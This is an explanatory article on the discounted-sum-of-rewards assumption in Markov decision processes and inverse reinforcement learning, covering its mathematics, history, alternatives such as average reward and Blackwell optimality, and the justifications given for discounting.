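# The discounted sum of rewards in Markov decision processes and inverse reinforcement learning

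## The decision model and what the assumption says

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of choices in surroundings that respond partly by chance. After every choice the agent receives a number, its reward. Operations researchers use MDPs to schedule repairs, economists to study saving, and computer scientists to train programs that play games or steer robots. Nearly all of this work assumes that the agent maximises the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by the t-th power of a fixed discount factor. Researchers can use this assumption to compute good behaviour from known rewards, or to estimate unknown rewards from observed behaviour. In the second case, a wrong assumption can lead them to misjudge what the agent wants.

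### States, policies and returns

An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the agent lands in state s′ after it takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each step, and some authors let it depend on the next state as well. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), lies between 0 and 1. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also include a probability distribution over the first state and a horizon, which is the number of steps before the process stops and may be infinite. Other writers often leave these two implicit.

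A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy passes through a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The probability of a trajectory is the product of all the chances along the way:

P(trajectory) = P(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The agent controls only the π factors. Its best action may depend on how many steps remain if the horizon is finite, but with an infinite horizon the problem from a given state is the same at every time step, so Gleave and Toyer let the policy depend only on the state.

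The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along one trajectory:

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … = Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)

At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, while at γ = 1 all rewards count equally, which makes sense when the process is sure to end. For values in between, a reward counts for less the later it arrives. Murphy's (2025) survey *Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 when it is 15 steps away and 0.84 when it is 17 steps away. A γ below 1 also keeps the sum finite when the process never ends, provided the rewards are bounded.

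The return depends on chance, so the agent has to compare average, or expected, returns. The value of a state under a policy, V^π(s), is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. The Q-value, Q^π(s, a), is the expected return of an agent that starts in s, takes action a, and then follows π. V⋆(s) and Q⋆(s, a) are the same quantities for the best possible policy.

Because every step of delay costs the same factor, the return from today equals today's reward plus γ times the return from tomorrow. Applied to the best policy, this gives the Bellman equation:

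V⋆(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V⋆(s′) ], where the sum is over the possible next states s′.

The value of a state is the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state that any available action can give. The bracketed expression is Q⋆(s, a). An agent that knows Q⋆ doesn't need to plan any further, because it can take the action with the highest Q-value in each state it reaches.

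### Five now or ten later

Suppose an agent can either take a reward of 5 immediately or wait and receive rewards of 0, 0 and then 10. The process ends after either the 5 or the 10. The 10 arrives two steps later than the 5 would have.

The return from taking is 5. The return from waiting is 0 + γ × 0 + γ² × 10 = 10γ². The Bellman equation gives the same value by working backward. The state in which the agent collects the 10 is worth 10 and the state before it is worth 10γ, so the Q-value of waiting at the start is 10γ². Waiting is better when 10γ² exceeds 5, which means γ exceeds √0.5, or about 0.707. For example, an agent with γ = 0.9 values waiting at 8.1 and waits, while an agent with γ = 0.6 values it at 3.6 and takes the money.

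Only the ratio of the two rewards matters to this choice. If the amounts were 1 and 2, or 500 and 1,000, the threshold would still be 0.707.

### Four claims in one formula

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, write the assumption down as an assumption, which is less common than one might expect: the agent's utility at time t is the total discounted return from time t onwards. (Their formula counts the discounting from date zero instead of from t. This multiplies every option at time t by the same factor and so, for γ above 0, changes no choice.) They add in a footnote that many other forms of utility would fit their framework. It helps to split the assumption into the separate things it commits one to:

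1. The utility of a trajectory is a sum, with one term for each step.
2. Each term depends only on what happens at its own step.
3. The weight on a term t steps away is γᵗ, for a single γ that never changes.
4. Faced with chance, the agent maximises the expectation of this sum.

An agent can violate any one of these and still satisfy the other three.

The first part of the assumption is that the agent adds up its discounted rewards. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a critical review of the economic evidence, call this property utility independence and remark that economists have rarely discussed it. It rules out any preference, beyond discounting, about how rewards are spread over time, so a flat sequence and one that rises and falls sharply must be equally good if their discounted totals are equal. An agent might instead judge a trajectory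 by its largest single discounted reward. Offered 5 now and 5 at the next step, or 6 now and nothing after, such an agent picks the 6. At γ = 0.9, an agent that adds picks the pair, for a total of 9.5. The two agents would always make the same choice between five now and ten later, since each option contains only one nonzero reward.

A different restriction is that each term depends only on its own step, which Frederick and colleagues discuss as consumption independence. In their example, the assumption means that a preference between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight can't depend on where one ate last night, though most people's preferences do. In an MDP, how much this restricts preferences depends on what the modeller includes in the state. If the state records last night's meal, the reward function can give a lower reward for a second Italian dinner in a row, and the formula holds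 again. More generally, Murphy points out that a modeller can always enlarge the state until it contains whatever part of the past matters.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis give the example of an agent that collects gold coins in a maze with traps. Its utility is the logarithm of the number of coins if it gets out, and zero otherwise. The second coin adds 0.69 to this utility and the eleventh adds only 0.10, so no fixed reward per coin can represent it. But if the state includes the number of coins the agent is carrying, γ is 1, and the agent receives the whole logarithm as a reward at the exit, then its utility is a sum of step-by-step rewards. Whether an agent violates the restriction therefore depends on how the states are defined as well as on the agent.

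The weights could also follow a different curve, as in hyperbolic discounting, where a reward t steps away gets the weight 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k above 0. In the example, waiting is then worth 10/(1 + 2k), which beats 5 when k is below 0.5. A single choice is weak evidence of which curve the agent uses, because k = 0.25 and γ = 0.816 both give a reward two steps away a weight of about 0.67. For a reward ten steps away, the weights are 0.29 and 0.13 respectively. A modeller might also keep multiplying by a discount factor at each step but let that factor vary. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that several researchers already let it vary from one state or transition to another, and defends a version of this on grounds of rationality.

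Expectation matters only when outcomes are uncertain. Let γ be 1, and suppose the 10 arrives with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing does. Waiting has an expected return of 6, so the standard agent waits. An agent that maximises its worst-case return takes the 5. So does an agent that maximises the expected square root of its return, since 0.6 × √10 is about 1.90 and √5 is about 2.24. This last agent also maximises an expected utility, but its utility is no longer the sum of its rewards. Its choices can differ from the standard agent's only when at least one option is risky.

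### Utility, and reasoning back from behaviour

In decision theory, utility is a number attached to a whole outcome. An agent fits expected utility theory if it prefers one lottery over outcomes to another exactly when the first has the higher probability-weighted average utility. Pitis restates John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent whose preferences satisfy a few axioms has such a utility function, unique except for its zero point and unit. Reward is a number attached to a single step rather than a whole outcome. The assumption relates the two by setting the utility of a trajectory equal to its return.

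Much of the assumption's appeal is that it greatly reduces the number of values needed to specify the utilities of trajectories. A process with ten states, two actions and twenty steps allows more than a million different sequences of actions, and even more trajectories if the transitions are random. Each trajectory could have its own utility, but under the assumption, twenty rewards (one for each pair of state and action) and one γ determine them all.

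Preference elicitation is the task of finding out what a decision maker prefers, and by how much, from their answers or choices. The strength of a preference is usually measured with gambles. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. If a person is indifferent between a middling outcome for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the middling outcome has a utility of 0.7.

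Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour in a known environment. The observer sees states and actions but no rewards, and treats each action as evidence of the agent's preferences. For example, if an agent with γ = 0.9 passes up one reward for another that arrives two steps later, an observer who doesn't know either amount can conclude that the later reward is at least 1/0.81, or about 1.23, times the earlier one.

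That conclusion relies on the agent never making mistakes. Every such inference needs a behavioural model, an assumed rule that maps a reward function to the behaviour it produces. Perfect optimality is the simplest rule, but a single mistake can be impossible to reconcile with the true rewards. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis instead assume that the agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β Q⋆(s, a)), where a higher β means it picks the best action more reliably. Many later authors call this rule Boltzmann-rational. With γ = 0.9, the Q-values in the example are 8.1 for waiting and 5 for the other action, so the agent waits about 96% of the time at β = 1 and about 58% at β = 0.1. Gleave and Toyer describe a similar model in which the agent maximises its return plus a bonus for randomising between actions, which lets the observer treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes.

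### Where the assumption came from

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the discounted sum in its modern form in 1937, in a short article, "A Note on Measurement of Utility". As the title suggests, he wanted to measure utility rather than to explain patience. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, reconstructs the procedure. A person receives a sum of money, can earn interest at rate r on whatever remains unspent, and decides how fast to spend it. Samuelson supposed that the person maximises ∫ U(x) e^(−ρt) dt, where x is the rate of spending at time t, U is its utility at that moment and ρ is a constant discount rate. (Over steps of length one, this amounts to γ = e^(−ρ), so a rate of 5% corresponds to a γ of about 0.95.) At the optimum, the marginal utility of spending at time t equals λe^((ρ−r)t) for some constant λ. An observer who sees how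 much the person spends at each date can therefore work out the marginal utility at each level of spending, and add up these values to recover U, except for its unit and its zero. The observer can also find ρ, because it equals the interest rate at which spending stays level.

This is recognisably the inverse problem that computer scientists took up sixty years later. The discounted sum entered modern economics as a way to infer preferences from behaviour, and Fievet reads the theory of choice over time as a by-product.

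Samuelson did not much believe in the formula. He called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise an integral of this kind, and he took the constant rate "for simplicity". Frederick and colleagues point out that he also disavowed any link between this utility and welfare. In 1952 he observed that the wine he drank yesterday could well affect his choice between wine and milk today. Economists adopted the formula anyway, and Frederick and colleagues attribute its success to its simplicity and its likeness to compound interest rather than to evidence that it was true.

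The mathematics of sequential decisions developed separately. Lloyd Shapley's "Stochastic Games" (1953) studied two opponents who move from state to state and collect payoffs, with some chance at every step that the game stops. A constant chance of stopping has the same effect on expected payoffs as a discount factor. Richard Bellman named the one-agent problem in "A Markovian Decision Process" (1957), which according to Pitis grew out of a question about when to replace equipment. Ronald Howard's *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960) gave a practical way to solve it, policy iteration, which alternates between computing the value of a policy and improving it. David Blackwell, in "Discrete Dynamic Programming" (1962), proved that when there are finitely many states and actions, there is a single policy that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1.

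The assumption is mild in a problem like equipment replacement, where the rewards are sums of money and the discount factor can come from an interest rate. It is stronger when the rewards represent what a person or an animal cares about, a use that came with the inverse problem. Stuart Russell posed that problem in 1998, in "Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments", and Andrew Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms for it in 2000. Pitis, writing in 2019, knew of no study that had justified the MDP directly from axioms as a general model of rationality.

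The reward hypothesis is a much bolder claim. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expectation of "the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal (reward)". This wording keeps the sum and the expectation but leaves out the discount factor. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, traces the hypothesis to the computer scientist Richard Sutton in 2004. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count it among the dogmas that have shaped their field. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to specify exactly what goals and purposes must be like for it to hold, rather than affirm or refute it.

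## How the discount factor keeps utility finite

Without a discount factor, the sum in the reward hypothesis may not be finite when a process never ends. If one agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever and another receives 2, both totals are infinite, so comparing them can't show that the second agent does better. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the totals are 10 and 20.

### The bound and the tail

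Suppose that every reward lies between −M and M, for some fixed number M, and that γ is below 1. The return is then at most what the agent would get if every reward were M. Over the first n steps that comes to

M + γM + γ²M + … + γⁿ⁻¹M = M(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

As n grows, γⁿ shrinks towards 0 and the sum approaches M/(1 − γ). The same reasoning with −M gives the lower limit. Every return, and therefore every expected return, satisfies

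−M/(1 − γ) ≤ G ≤ M/(1 − γ)

The guarantee needs both bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. If the reward at step t is cᵗ, its discounted value is (cγ)ᵗ, and the sum is infinite whenever cγ is 1 or more. At γ = 0.9, rewards that start at 1 and grow by 10% a step have a finite return of 100, but rewards that grow by 12% a step have an infinite return. An MDP with finitely many states and actions can't produce such growth, because it has only finitely many different rewards. If γ is 1 and the process never ends, even a constant reward of 1 has an infinite sum, and rewards that alternate between 1 and −1 have a running total that keeps switching between 1 and 0.

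The weights must also decline fast enough to have a finite sum. Naik, Shariff and colleagues note in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) that hyperbolic weights, 1/(1 + kt), fall too slowly. Other curves do fall fast enough, such as 1/(t² + t) starting from t = 1. So requiring finite utility rules out some weightings, but it doesn't single out γᵗ.

The same series shows how little the distant future can contribute. The rewards from step n onwards are worth at most γⁿM/(1 − γ), which is a share γⁿ of the whole bound. For M = 1:

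| γ | Bound on the return | Steps until the tail is below 1% of the bound | Most that everything after 1,000 steps can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 | less than 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 459 | about 0.004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,603 | about 368 |

*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats a common rule of thumb that the agent looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead and that later rewards count for very little. The rule is a useful guide to scale but a poor cutoff, because at γ = 0.99 it gives 100 steps, and 37% of the total discount weight still lies beyond them.

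When rewards are bounded and γ is fixed, the tail bound implies that an outcome has little effect on the agent's utility if it starts late enough, however long it lasts. At γ = 0.99 and M = 1, the best and worst possible futures after 1,000 steps differ by less than 0.009 in discounted utility. An extra reward of 0.01 today therefore outweighs anything that could happen after those 1,000 steps, even the lowest possible reward at every later step. If each step is a day, 1,000 steps is less than three years.

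### What finiteness makes possible

When all expected returns are finite, an agent can compare any two policies from a given starting state. Without discounting, this can fail even for simple streams of rewards. Bowling and colleagues, who want one definition that also covers undiscounted sums, weakly prefer one policy to another if its expected running total is at least as high at every step after some point. This definition ranks 2, 1, 1, 1, … above 1, 1, 1, 1, …, because the first stream's total is always ahead by 1 even though both totals grow to infinity. But it can't rank the repeating stream 2, 0, 0, 2 against a constant 1, because the difference between their running totals cycles through 1, 0, −1, 0 and neither stream stays ahead. With discounting, the repeating stream is better for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, because its larger rewards come slightly earlier on balance.

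Discounting also gives a reliable way to compute the optimal values. The right-hand side of the Bellman equation is a procedure that takes any guess v about the values of the states and returns a new guess:

(Tv)(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

Suppose two guesses differ by at most d in every state. Their averages over the possible next states also differ by at most d, so multiplying by γ leaves the bracketed expressions at most γd apart. Taking the maximum over actions can't make the difference larger than γd. Each application of T therefore shrinks the largest difference between any two guesses to at most γ times its previous size, which makes T a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, exactly one set of values satisfies the Bellman equation, and applying T repeatedly converges to it from any starting guess.

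This repeated application is value iteration. If the first guess is zero everywhere, its error is at most M/(1 − γ), and after k rounds the error is at most γᵏM/(1 − γ). This is the same as the tail bound, since k rounds from zero give the best return that the agent can collect in k steps. In the choice between five now and ten later, with γ = 0.9, the first two rounds value the start at 5 because the 10 arrives only at the third step. The third round gives the correct value, 8.1. For M = 1, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 takes 66 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 917 at γ = 0.99.

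Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) point out in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* that the contraction fails without γ. For example, if there is only one state, and its only action gives a reward of 0 and returns to that state, then the Bellman equation at γ = 1 is v = v, which every number solves.

A finite MDP also has a stationary policy, meaning one that depends only on the current state, that is at least as good as every other policy from every state. Suppose the agent always takes an action that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation. Applying the equation n times shows that V⋆ equals the expected discounted reward from the first n steps plus γⁿ times the expected V⋆ of the state reached. The last term vanishes as n grows, because V⋆ is bounded, so the policy earns exactly V⋆. The same calculation shows that any other policy, even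 one that depends on the time or the full history, earns at most V⋆, because no action can exceed the maximum. With a finite horizon, the best action can depend on the time left. Dewanto and Gallagher give the example of a basketball player, for whom a shot from beyond half court makes sense only in the final seconds.

### Bounded utility and the St Petersburg gamble

Concern about infinite utility is older than MDPs. In the St Petersburg game, someone flips a fair coin until it lands tails and pays the player 2ⁿ dollars if that takes n flips. The expected payment is 2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 + 8 × 1/8 + …, or 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* credits the problem to Nicolaus Bernoulli, whose relative Daniel published it in 1738. A player who maximises expected money should pay any finite price to enter, but the philosopher Ian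 Hacking guessed that few people would pay even $25.

Daniel Bernoulli answered that utility grows more slowly than money. If utility is the logarithm of money, the game is worth only as much as $4 for certain. But Karl Menger showed that larger prizes bring the paradox back for any unbounded utility function, since one can choose an nth prize with utility at least 2ⁿ. An agent can't meaningfully compare such gambles. A 1% chance to play a game with infinite expected utility also has infinite expected utility, so the agent has no reason to prefer playing for certain.

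Discounting alone doesn't rule out infinite expected utility. Suppose the coin is tossed once per step, so that a prize won on toss n arrives n steps from now. The original game then has an expected return of γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which is 9 at γ = 0.9. But prizes of (2/γ)ⁿ make the expected return infinite again. If every reward also lies between −M and M, such a gamble is impossible, because no trajectory has a utility above M/(1 − γ).

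Whether decision theory requires bounded utility depends on the axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, applied to lotteries with finitely many outcomes, permits unbounded utility, while Peter Fishburn proved that Leonard Savage's axioms for choice under uncertainty imply that utility is bounded. Assuming bounded utility can also restrict the discount factor. Pitis reports that Meyer (1976) and Epstein (1983) assumed bounded utility over all streams of outcomes and concluded that the discount factor never exceeds 1. Pitis drops this assumption, which allows factors above 1 in some states.

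The size of the bound has no meaning by itself because utility has no fixed unit or zero point. An agent whose returns reach 100 isn't ten times better off, or ten times more ambitious, than one whose returns reach 10. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the bound by 10 but doesn't change the agent's choices. Neither does adding a constant c to every reward in an endless process, which raises every return by c/(1 − γ). Ratios between differences in utility do have meaning, and the tail share γⁿ is one such ratio.

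Shifting the zero point of the rewards is sure to preserve the agent's preferences only if all the options last equally long. Suppose the agent in the two-reward example receives an extra 1 at each step until the process ends. Taking is then worth 6 and waiting is worth 1 + γ + 11γ². The discount factor above which the agent prefers to wait falls from 0.707 to about 0.63, because waiting collects the extra reward three times and taking collects it once.

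### How much the choice of γ matters

When γ is close to 1, small changes have large effects on values. Raising it from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant stream of 1s from 100 to about 111, or 11%. Raising it from 0.900 to 0.901 adds only 1%. In general, moving from γ to a higher γ′ changes the return of a fixed stream by at most

M(γ′ − γ) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

and a constant stream of M reaches this limit. Dewanto and Gallagher quote the same expression, from work by Petrik and Scherrer, as a bound on the error in optimal values when the discount factor is too low.

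Much of this change has no effect on decisions. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses a result from Blackwell (1962) to split a policy's value in a state into three parts: the policy's long-run average reward divided by 1 − γ, a term for how favourable the state is, and an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1. The first part is the same in every state, at least when the starting state has no lasting effect on the process. In the paper's example, a process cycles through states A, B and C and earns 3 each time it moves from A to B. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 lifts A's value from 11.07 to 101.01 and B's from 8.97 to 98.99, but the difference between them only falls from 2.10 to 2.02.

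Decisions can still change as γ rises, and more than once. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, compare a reward of 1 now with the stream 0, 6, −8. The stream is worth 6γ − 8γ², which exceeds 1 only when γ is between 0.25 and 0.5. An agent with γ = 0.4 therefore takes the stream. An impatient agent with γ = 0.2 takes the 1 because it discounts the 6 too heavily, and a patient agent with γ = 0.9 takes the 1 because the later loss of 8 outweighs the 6. They also prove that one can build an MDP in which the ranking of two policies reverses any chosen number of times as γ rises.

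### Episodes, averages and Blackwell optimality

The simplest way to do without discounting is to study tasks that end. If an episode lasts at most N steps and each reward is between −M and M, the undiscounted return is between −NM and NM. If there is no fixed limit, bounded rewards don't guarantee a finite return, since an agent that earns 1 per step and can keep the episode from ending can collect an infinite total. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) therefore separately assumes that values are finite. Under that assumption, an optimal policy exists when there are finitely many states and actions.

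Discounting an episodic task can change its goal. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) examines tasks with a constant reward per step and a fixed value V for reaching the end. With a reward of 1 for n steps, the discounted return is

1/(1 − γ) + γⁿ(V − 1/(1 − γ))

With discounting at γ = 0.9, an agent does best to continue for as long as possible if V is below 10 and to stop as soon as possible if V is above 10. The undiscounted sum of the step rewards is always higher the longer the agent continues. The two objectives can therefore rank the options in the same order or in exactly opposite orders, depending on V.

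For processes that don't end, the main alternative to discounting is the long-run average reward per step. It lies between −M and M and gives distant rewards the same weight as near ones. But rewards that occur only finitely many times don't affect it. In the two-reward example, both options have an average of zero, so the average gives no reason to prefer 10 to 5, or either of them to nothing. The average can also jump when the policy changes slightly, as Grand-Clément and Petrik point out. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it makes a mistake, and 0 forever afterwards. If it never makes a mistake, its average is 1, but if it has any fixed positive probability of making one at each step, its average is 0. With γ = 0.99, a mistake probability of 0.001 lowers the discounted value only from 100 to about 91.

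Blackwell optimality avoids the first of these problems. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor above some threshold below 1. Waiting for the 10 meets this definition, with a threshold of 0.707. By Blackwell's theorem, every finite MDP has such a policy. The proof uses the fact that each policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies either coincide for every γ or cross finitely many times. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies, their ranking stops changing above some γ below 1. Every Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest possible average reward, but a policy with the highest average reward may not be Blackwell-optimal, as the two-reward example shows.

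Solving the problem with γ close enough to 1 gives such a policy, but Grand-Clément and Petrik show that exceeding the usual threshold doesn't guarantee this. They add a third option to their example, the stream 0, 8/3, −16/9, whose value peaks at 1 when γ = 0.75. Taking the immediate 1 is optimal for every γ from 0.5 upwards, but solving the problem at γ = 0.75 may give the third option, which ties there and is worse at every higher γ. They therefore define a stricter Blackwell discount factor, above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal, and note that Dewanto and Gallagher had used the name for the weaker threshold.

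Grand-Clément and Petrik also give a formula for a γ guaranteed to be high enough. For three states, deterministic transitions and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, it gives a γ about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ below 1, too close to 1 for ordinary double-precision arithmetic to tell them apart. The formula covers the worst case, and the true threshold is often much lower. In one small navigation task, Dewanto and Gallagher found that a γ of about 0.83 was enough.

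### The objection to discounting in continuing tasks

In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik and colleagues argue that discounting doesn't fit tasks that continue indefinitely when the agent can't represent every policy. Large problems have too many states for a table of actions, so programmers use function approximation, in which a formula or neural network with limited parameters treats similar states alike. The agent then usually can't represent the best policy overall, so it needs the best of those it can. But under the usual definition, a policy is optimal only if it does at least as well as every alternative in every state, and there may be no such policy among those available.

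Suppose, for example, that an agent can't tell state A from state B, and the process switches between them with probability 0.1 at each step, whatever the agent does. Action x earns 1 in A and nothing in B, while action y earns nothing in A and 2 in B. At γ = 0.9, always choosing x is worth 6.79 from A and 3.21 from B. Always choosing y is worth 6.43 from A and 13.57 from B. So x is better from A and y is better from B, and since a random mixture of the two has values in between, no available policy is best from both. An agent that could distinguish the states would choose x in A and y in B, which is best from either state.

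The natural reply is to fix the probabilities of the starting states and maximise the expected return from there. Each policy then has a single value, so a best available policy is well defined if the maximum exists. Naik and colleagues object that this gives too much importance to the beginning of an agent's life, when the agent may never return to its starting states. They prefer to weight each state by the share of time the agent spends in it, but then the discount factor no longer affects how policies rank. An agent whose starting state is drawn from these long-run proportions expects the same average reward at every step, so its expected discounted return is that average divided by 1 − γ. In the example, the agent spends half its time in each state, so the average rewards are 0.5 for x and 1 for y, and the discounted returns are 5 and 10. Changing γ rescales both returns but never reverses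 their order.

Others find the starting-state objective reasonable. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls it arguably the more natural choice when the goal is to produce a single good policy at the end of learning. Dewanto and Gallagher accept it as a relaxation of the requirement that a policy be optimal in every state, though they prefer average reward when the environment gives no reason to discount.

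The title of Naik and colleagues' paper claims more than their argument establishes, since maximising discounted return from a given start is an optimisation problem. They object that it is the wrong problem for a designer who cares about long-run performance. This objection is much weaker if γ describes the agent's own preferences. An agent in A that values later rewards less has a reason to favour x, and its present state deserves special weight because that is where it has to choose.

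Many practitioners seem to care about the long run. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) observes that researchers usually judge algorithms by total or average reward, and describes the discounted objective as a "crutch". Policy gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters step by step to improve its return. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) found that most of these methods leave the discount factor out of one part of the calculation and so don't optimise the discounted objective. Some later work adopts this argument, including *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), which uses it to justify an average-reward objective for pricing programs.

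In their 2024 paper on reward centering, Naik and colleagues keep discounting but treat γ as a setting of the algorithm, with average reward as the goal. Their method subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from each reward. This removes a large constant shared by the values of all states, which makes the values easier to learn when γ is near 1. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that the method improved or maintained the performance of every algorithm tested. When γ is used this way, it isn't evidence of how much anyone prefers earlier rewards to later ones.

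## Reasons for discounting, and why the weights are powers of one number

A discount factor below 1 keeps returns finite, which is mathematically convenient but doesn't explain why later rewards should matter less. Economists and computer scientists have also justified discounting by interest rates, the risk that the process ends, human impatience and errors in the agent's model of the world. These reasons justify different uses of γ, and only some explain why the weights should be powers of a single number.

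### Interest and survival

The least controversial reason for discounting applies to money. Someone who can borrow and lend at an interest rate r per step can turn 1 now into (1 + r)ᵗ after t steps, so a payment of 1 in t steps is worth 1/(1 + r)ᵗ today. This is exponential discounting with γ = 1/(1 + r). At 5% a step, a payment of 10 in two steps is worth about 9.07 now. If the rewards in the two-reward example are sums of money, the agent should take the 5 only if the interest rate is above 41% a step.

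*A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (Ramsey, 1928) points out that the argument applies to money but not to wellbeing. Anyone who can borrow and lend at rate r has to value an extra £1 now and an extra £(1 + r) next year equally, because they can exchange one for the other. This doesn't determine how much they care about next year's enjoyment. For instance, a person who expects to be richer next year will get less enjoyment from an extra pound then than now.

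Survival gives a reason that does apply to wellbeing. Suppose the agent cares equally about rewards at every date, but the process might stop. After each step it continues with probability γ and ends with probability 1 − γ, whatever the agent has done. The agent collects the reward at step t only if the process has continued t times in a row, which has probability γᵗ. If Rₜ is the reward that the agent would get at step t with the process still running, the expected undiscounted total is

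Σ P(still running at step t) × E[Rₜ] = Σ γᵗ E[Rₜ]

This is the expected return with discount factor γ, so the two descriptions rank all policies the same way. At γ = 0.9, the process lasts ten steps on average. An agent that waits in the two-reward example has an 81% chance of surviving to collect the 10, so its expected total is 8.1, the same as the discounted value. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) justifies exponential discounting philosophically by supposing that the agent may die at any step and doesn't care what happens afterwards.

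Discounting is equivalent to a chance of stopping at each step only if that chance is constant and beyond the agent's control. If the agent's actions can change the chance, it has to be included in the transition probabilities. The equivalence also holds only when the agent maximises its expected total reward. Suppose γ is 0.8, and an agent that maximises the expected square root of its total can have 5 now or 10 two steps later. If γ is the chance of continuing at each step, the agent has a 64% chance of receiving the 10, which gives an expected square root of 2.02. This is less than √5, or 2.24, so the agent takes the 5. If the 10 were certain to arrive but discounted to 6.4, its square root would be 2.53 and the agent would wait.

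When there are separate reasons for discounting, their discount factors multiply. With 5% interest and a 2% chance of stopping at each step, the discount factor for money is 0.98/1.05, or about 0.933.

### Impatience and Ramsey's objection

People also seem to prefer earlier pleasures just because they come sooner. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, quotes Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who thought it one of the "most pregnant facts of experience" that we care less about future pleasures and pains simply because they are future. William Stanley Jevons believed that sensible people would discount only for uncertainty, but observed that people also discount for remoteness. This impatience justifies discounting in a model of how people choose, but it doesn't show that they choose well or imply that the weights are powers of one number.

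Ramsey rejected discounting for time alone as a guide to policy. When he asked how much of its income a nation should save, he assumed that later enjoyments count as much as earlier ones. He wrote that discounting them is "ethically indefensible" and comes from a weak imagination. With a γ of 0.95 per year, wellbeing a century from now gets a weight of about 0.6%, so a benefit to one person today outweighs the same benefit to 168 people then, solely because of the date. His objection doesn't apply to discounting for the risk that those people will never exist.

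Strotz replied that equal weights make no sense when a fixed stock of goods has to last for infinitely many generations. If each extra unit benefits a generation less than the one before, moving some goods from a generation with a larger share to one with a smaller share always raises the total benefit. But an equal division among infinitely many generations gives each of them nothing, so no best plan exists. With γ below 1, a best plan does exist, and the shares shrink over time. This is a good argument against equal weights in that problem, but it doesn't show that later wellbeing matters less.

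Ramsey's problem has a solution without discounting because capital can grow and he assumed a highest attainable level of enjoyment, which he called Bliss. He minimised the total amount by which enjoyment falls short of Bliss, and this total can be finite. In his illustration, a family with £500 a year should save about £300. He admitted that the rule requires far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. Some might take this as a reason to discount, though the £300 depends on a table of utilities he made up for the example.

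The objection may still apply when an agent discounts only its own rewards and its impatience harms nobody else. Strotz described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", and thought that choosing between their interests was as hard as choosing between the interests of different people.

### Planning with an estimated model

An agent may also do better with a lower discount factor when it doesn't know its environment well. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies an agent that estimates the transition probabilities from data and then follows the best policy for the estimated model. The problem fixes the discount factor that measures success, but the agent can plan with a different one. If its model is exact, it can't do better than to plan with the original factor. If its model is estimated, it can often earn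 more by the original measure when it plans with a lower factor.

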